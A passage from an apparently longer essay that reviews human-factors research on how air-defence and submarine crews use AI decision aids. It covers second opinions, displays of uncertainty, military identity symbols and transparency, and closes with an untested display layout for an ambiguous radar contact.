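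*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an experiment comparing weighted evidence with two alternatives, an AI recommendation and an explanation alone. People who saw weighted evidence rejected good advice less often than people who saw only an explanation. A later paper from the same project, *Towards the New XAI* (2024), reports that weighted evidence led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either alternative. However, people who saw weighted evidence were slightly more likely to reject the AI when it was right than people who saw a recommendation.

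*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the idea to medical images with a tool that displays positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. But *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, points out that this kind of aid takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

Letting users choose which explanations to see creates another risk. A crew who are sure they are looking at a fighter may ask for evidence about fighters and never open the page on airliners. Software could guard against this by always showing the strongest alternative identification. An older investment program described by DRDC Valcartier went further and had two critics, an "angel" that defended the user's plan and a "devil" that attacked it. Its designers suggested turning one of them down to offset a user's optimism or pessimism. In an air-defence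 system, that setting could push a crew towards firing or holding fire, so somebody would have to approve it as carefully as a rule of engagement.

### A second adviser

A designer can also show a second opinion from another model or person, rather than have one aid present several answers. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this in three experiments. When a second opinion always appeared beside the AI's recommendation, people followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another model. When people could choose to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes avoided bad advice without rejecting more of the good advice.

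A permanent second opinion can therefore lower reliance without making it more appropriate. For example, suppose two advisers answer 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contact is hostile, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 62 questions and are right on 56 of those. They disagree on the other 38, and the better adviser is right on 24 of them.

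An operator who always follows the better adviser gets 80 right. One who accepts every agreement and tosses a coin over every disagreement gets 56 + 19 = 75. To gain from the second opinion, the operator must be right on more than 24 of the 38 disputed contacts, or 63%. An operator who can correctly resolve 80% of them with a radio call or another sensor gets about 86 right in all. In that case, the second opinion is useful because the operator can use the disagreements to identify which 38 contacts to check.

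The calculation changes if both advisers learned from the same data or read the same record. Suppose they are as accurate as before, but the second repeats 15 of the first one's 20 mistakes instead of six:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions on which they agree | 62 | 80 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 90% | 81% |
| Questions on which they disagree | 38 | 20 |
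| First adviser's mistakes exposed by disagreement | 14 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

When the advisers share data, they agree more often, but their agreement is barely better evidence than the first adviser's answer alone. An operator who treats that agreement as 90% reliable will be overconfident. A less accurate second adviser with its own source, such as recent satellite images of the Minab school, can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that reads the same record as the first.

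A colleague who has already seen the AI's answer, or heard it over the headset, is no longer giving an independent opinion. The display should therefore show what each opinion is based on, as it should for sensors that share a piece of equipment. Ideally, each adviser should also answer before learning the other's opinion.

### When an alternative is worth showing

The list of explanations needs to be short. Two are easy to compare, but a crew that gets six may just return to the one at the top. The two most likely explanations are not always the right ones to show. If there is a 5% chance that an aircraft is an airliner, the display should show that before the crew fires, because the mistake would be irreversible. A 10% chance that it is a patrol aircraft may not matter if the crew would treat it like a fighter.

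Each explanation also needs a probability, even a rough one based on past cases. Without it, a remote possibility can look as likely as the leading explanation. If there are too few past cases to estimate a probability, labeling the explanation "possible, likelihood unknown" is more honest than listing it as if it were as likely as the others.

Showing alternatives helps most when the operator can still check which one is correct. Suppose a contact is 60% likely to be an airliner and 40% likely to be an attacker. If 80% of airliners answer a radio call and only 5% of attackers do, an answer raises the chance of an airliner to 96%, and silence raises the chance of an attacker to 76%. A line such as "Airliner or attacker: call on the civil emergency frequency" is therefore more useful to the crew than the two names alone.

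If there is no time for the call, a second explanation may only delay a decision the crew has to make anyway, so crews should plan what to do if nobody has settled the question. The participants in Cresswell's experiment had no deadline, so their response times are weak evidence of how long a crew under attack would take.

Designers should also test such displays with bad advice. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers want organisations to evaluate algorithms together with their users, and to cover cases where the technology performs well, moderately and poorly. Layton's pilots did well in three of their four cases. Without the fourth, the flight to San Antonio, the trial would have shown only that some routes used a little more fuel.

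## How much an operator can take in: experiments on symbols, layout and workload

A crew that has to read rival explanations, probabilities, observation times and sensor faults for every contact may end up reading none of them. This is the main objection to showing these signals separately, and it applies even if every value is correct.

According to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026), people perform best with a moderate workload. Overloaded operators make more errors and can lose track of the situation. Operators with too little to do get bored and inattentive, and also make more errors. If the crew only has to approve a recommendation on a screen, they could therefore become inattentive and make more errors.

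The attention a value takes depends partly on what the operator has to do with it. "Standard deviation 316 m" is short, but an operator who wants to know whether the contact could be inside an air corridor has to turn it into an area on the map. Software could draw that area instead.

### Drawing uncertainty

A submarine that only listens can tell which direction a sound comes from, but not how far away the source is or where it is heading. Software estimates these from how the direction changes over time, and several very different answers may fit the same sounds. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) compared two displays of the possible answers. One drew them as lines and shaded areas, and the other listed the most likely ones in a table. Fifteen officers who taught at the US Navy's submarine school used each display for one simulated contact. They steered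 their own boat to improve the estimate and announced when it was good enough to fire a torpedo.

The officers would have hit the target 80% of the time with the drawings and 62% with the table. They took an average of 582 seconds with the drawings and 695 with the table, but times varied so much that the difference was not significant. The seven officers who taught tactics did equally well with both displays. All the improvement came from the eight who taught other subjects, such as navigation. They would have hit the target 75% of the time with the drawings, which implies only about one time in three with the table.

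These results are less firm than they look. The paper reports 27 hits and 10 misses, a total of 37, but 15 officers with two scenarios each should produce 30 results. If each percentage comes from 15 attempts, the officers had about 12 hits with the drawings and nine with the table. An ordinary chi-squared test on those numbers gives *p* = 0.23, so the difference could easily be chance. The drawings also contained more information, because they graded every possible answer while the table listed only a few. Every officer saw uncertainty displayed in some form, so the experiment can't show whether displaying it is better than leaving it out.

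In *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making*, Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994) compared drawings of uncertainty with verbal descriptions. The drawings improved distance estimates only when the ocean was noisy and the software had modelled the conditions properly.

Kirschenbaum and colleagues think a display of uncertainty works best when its form matches the question, for example, an area to show where something might be. They cite an experiment in which people judged when a ship would arrive at a pier. In the hardest conditions, an animation that grew larger or faster with uncertainty improved people's judgements, but numbers and drawings did not.

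A designer can show uncertainty about a contact's identity graphically, even though identity is not a spatial property. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) used blurred or blended icons for radar contacts that might be hostile or friendly. They first checked that people could put the icons in order of certainty. Participants then identified contacts on a simulated radar screen that showed blurred icons, blurred icons with a probability beside them, or clear icons with a probability. Those who saw only blurred icons did better than the other groups on some measures and equally well on the rest. Adding a probability to a blurred icon apparently did not help, and reading it may have taken some of the participants' attention.

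A follow-up, *Displaying uncertainty*, found few differences in performance between display formats, but people did better when the display distinguished more levels of uncertainty. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* suggests that format could still explain some of the conflicting results on showing an AI's uncertainty, because many people have trouble interpreting percentages.

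Blurring works for two identities because one scale runs from friend to hostile. The coastal contact from the numerical example has three possible identities, and no single blend can show 9% friend, 51% neutral and 40% hostile. Operators could also take a blurred icon to mean that the position is uncertain or the data is old.

### What a military identity symbol can express

Military displays already have a shorthand for doubtful identity. The US standard MIL-STD-2525 gives each contact a frame whose shape and colour show what kind of object it is and whose side it is on. NATO's equivalent, APP-6, uses the same basic system. Fletcher, Arnold and Cockshell (2011), in *Detection of Common Warfighting Symbology (MIL-STD-2525) Air Symbols*, compared two versions of the US symbols:

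| Identity | Colour | Version B | Version C (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Cyan | Plain frame | Plain frame |
| Assumed friend | Cyan | Small question mark | Frame dashed with white |
| Neutral | Green | Plain frame | Not tested |
| Suspect | Red | Small question mark | Frame dashed with white |
| Hostile | Red | Plain frame | Plain frame |
| Unknown | Yellow | Plain frame | Not tested |

Twenty-three employees of Australia's defence research organisation had to say whether a particular symbol was present among 10 or 40 others. With version B, each extra symbol added about 12 milliseconds to the search for a neutral or unknown contact, and an average of 25 milliseconds for the other four identities. With 40 symbols, the difference comes to only about half a second. More worryingly, when symbols overlapped, participants missed about 15% of the friend, assumed friend, suspect and hostile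 symbols.

Participants also found suspect contacts faster than hostile ones, because it is easier to spot a question mark than to notice that one is missing. Version C's dashed frame corrected this and made both symbols easier to find. But the same change made friends and assumed friends harder to find, since white dashes hardly stand out against cyan. A mark that works in one colour may therefore not work in another. The test used a plain black background without maps or text, so operators may miss more symbols on real screens.

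Each frame shows only one identity, so someone has to choose one for the coastal contact. "Neutral" is the most likely answer, but it doesn't show the 40% chance of "hostile". "Suspect" doesn't show that neutral is more likely, and "unknown" shows neither. The frame also doesn't show where the judgement came from. A "suspect" label could be based on radar evidence or on a rule about where the flight took off, as the first label on the Iranian airliner was in 1988.

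A symbol's frame can also imply permission to attack. Fletcher and colleagues want operators to be able to tell hostile tracks, which they may engage, from suspect tracks, which they may not. If crews read the frame that way, the identity symbol also serves as a policy status, and it will mislead them whenever an order forbids attacking a plainly hostile contact.

The standard allows icons inside the frame and text beside it, and some additions are worth the space. Winters, Hildebrand and colleagues (*Building Situation Awareness*) ran an experiment at a US Navy laboratory in which 45 people, most of them serving sailors, used a map of the Arabian Gulf with about 300 contacts. Participants whose symbols showed ship type found all the neutral tankers in 35 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for those who had to point at each ship and read a text box. A code for aircraft type cut the time to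 count suspect fighters from 30 seconds to 17. The extra codes did not slow participants in tasks where the codes were irrelevant.

People did worse with realistic three-dimensional icons. Three of the nine who used them counted a reconnaissance aircraft as a fighter because both had the same airframe.

Another task in the same experiment shows how long it takes to check a value that is not on the symbol. Participants had to find friendly aircraft that had not answered an electronic identification query, and the reply appeared only in the text box. With flat symbols, they took about 40 seconds to check 12 aircraft. At that rate, a crew would need more than two minutes to check 40 contacts, far too long for the crew of Gettysburg.

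### Aids that show their reasoning

Explanations take up more of the screen than symbols do, so they should be a harder test of what operators can absorb. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants directed unmanned vehicles with an aid that offered a preferred plan and a backup for each mission. They worked through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, meaning how much the aid revealed. The lowest level showed little more than the plans, the next added the aid's reasoning, and the highest also added its uncertainty.

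The aid's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the aid lacked outside information, such as recent intelligence or what the commander wanted. Participants performed better as the aid revealed more, and they took no longer to decide. Their workload did not rise on either their own ratings or objective measures, and they found the more transparent versions easier to use. But a related evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), reported that usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though performance rose.

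This is good evidence against the claim that more information always means more work. It also fits the experiments on confidence scores, in which people could correct the aid only when they had information it lacked. Mercado's participants had such information, and they could see from the reasoning where to apply it.

Later experiments with similar tasks had similar results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants judged its advice more accurately when they could see its reasoning, but showing its confidence did not help. The gain in accuracy from seeing the reasoning is moderate, and *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) puts it at 0.43 standard deviations in earlier experiments.

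*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the extra information from the recommendation. People with a large amount of extra information decided faster and reported a lower workload than people with a medium amount. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, although the researchers had expected it to help most without one. This weakens the case for designs that show only evidence and withhold the aid's answer, but operators who start from a recommendation may still anchor on it.

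Having more to read probably meant less work because some fields replace a calculation. A person choosing between two vehicles has to weigh fuel use, the environment and the importance of each, and a display that shows the comparison saves them that work. The results from the submarine officers give this some support. Remarks that went beyond what they could read off the screen, a sign of mental effort, made up 27% of what they said with the drawings and 31% with the table. But "Classifier 4.2" replaces no calculation, so the savings in these experiments don't justify putting it on the main screen.

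Reviews of this research have fairly few experiments to draw on. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found 17 controlled experiments across safety-critical fields. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara's review for the Australian defence department, treats performance, response time, awareness, usability and workload as separate outcomes, which is sensible because a display can improve one and harm another.

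The findings on workload conflict. Mercado and colleagues note that in previous research, transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a later dissertation on ship collision-avoidance displays, found effects on awareness and performance but not on workload. Added information therefore may overload people, but it doesn't have to. Participants in the tests with unmanned vehicles considered one mission at a time, whereas an air-defence crew with forty contacts must first decide which explanation to read.

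### Values used together and values checked separately

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the proximity compatibility principle, which helps designers decide where to put each value. A display should put two values close together if people have to combine them, and make a value easy to see separately if people have to judge it alone. Values can be "close" because they are a short distance apart, share a colour or are part of the same object.

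This is why an altitude graph suits an officer checking for a climb better than a single number does. The principle also explains why people in the combat identification experiment did better with a symbol that combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability, since they needed both for a single judgement.

Whether a contact exists and what it is are separate questions because each needs its own check. If a red symbol faded as confidence that the contact exists fell, the crew could not tell whether the doubt was about the contact being a missile or about the radar echo being a real object. Permission matters most when someone is about to act, so the display should show it beside the control that starts the action rather than in the contact's colour.

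One weakness of the principle is that a designer could use it to justify merging all the values into "Engage", since a decision to fire depends on all of them. But the crew have to check the values before combining them. Separate lines in one small panel let them do both, because they can read the lines together or stop at one that looks wrong.

Distance alone may matter less than the principle suggests. Winters and colleagues expected operators to work faster with a text box beside the contact than with one in the corner of the screen, because they would not have to look back and forth. They found no consistent difference, and in one of the four tasks operators were faster with the box in the corner.

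### A proposed layout for the coastal contact

The following layout applies these findings to the coastal contact at 14:03:00. It is a design proposal, and nobody has tested it. Four things would be visible on the map without any action by the operator:

| On the map | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Yellow "unknown" frame | No identity has reached 90% |
| Hollow frame | The probability of existence is below 0.85 |
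| Bar under the frame, with 9% cyan, 51% green and 40% red | What the contact might be, if it exists |
| "30 s" | The time since a radar last detected it |

The frame is hollow instead of dashed because dashes already mean "suspect" or "assumed friend" in version C. The standard lets designers turn the fill off, but crews would have to learn the new meaning of a hollow frame. The frame would have become hollow at 14:02:45, half a minute before the track was due to disappear. To limit clutter, the display would show the bar only when no identity has reached 90%, and the age only when a radar has missed the contact.

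On a map that shows 200 km across 1,000 pixels, a symbol 30 pixels wide covers 6 km. The 95% circle of possible positions, with a radius of 770 m, is about eight pixels across, so the symbol would hide it. The map would leave the circle out at this scale, and the circle should appear when the operator zooms in.

Pointing at the contact would open a seven-line text box, the same length that Winters and colleagues tested. The read-outs on Aegis ships at the time had about twice as many lines and would have covered twice as much of the map.

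1. Exists: 26%, down from 90%; two sweeps missed
2. Last seen 30 s ago by radar A; radar B is off
3. Position: 95% within 770 m if flying straight
4. If real: neutral 51%, hostile 40%, friend 9%
5. Identity based on: flight plans from 11:00; one unanswered challenge
6. Engagement forbidden without positive identification (duty commander, 13:40)
7. Next: switch on radar B; call by radio

The last line makes a recommendation because of the finding that extra information helped only alongside one. It recommends finding out more, which would do less harm than "Engage" if the recommendation were wrong. The sixth line would also appear beside the firing control. The model version, its settings and the detector's record would take one more click to reach.

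A strip along the edge of the screen should always show the state of each radar, the identification system and the no-strike list, even if that state is "not loaded". Otherwise, crews may take a missing warning to mean that everything works. The strip takes up one line for the whole screen instead of one for each contact.

The software also needs rules for when to interrupt the crew. If the radar misses each of forty contacts on 20% of sweeps, an alert for every miss would sound 32 times a minute. An alert only after three misses in a row would still sound about once a minute. Limiting that alert to the five contacts nearest the ship would reduce it to about once every eight minutes, which a crew could probably tolerate. A failure of the identification system should interrupt the crew once and then leave a mark on every contact it affects. A withdrawn approval should always interrupt anyone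 who is preparing to fire.

After a third miss, the contact would move from the map to a "lost contact" list. Summers and colleagues proposed this idea for enemy units that have moved. The coastal contact may never have existed, so its entry should show "7% likely to exist" along with its last position.

In this layout, overlapping symbols could hide the coloured bars, as they hid the question marks in the Australian test. Crews might also learn to ignore hollow frames, because most would mark waves or birds. The possible missile in the numerical example would get a hollow red frame, and a trial should measure how long someone takes to point another sensor at it.
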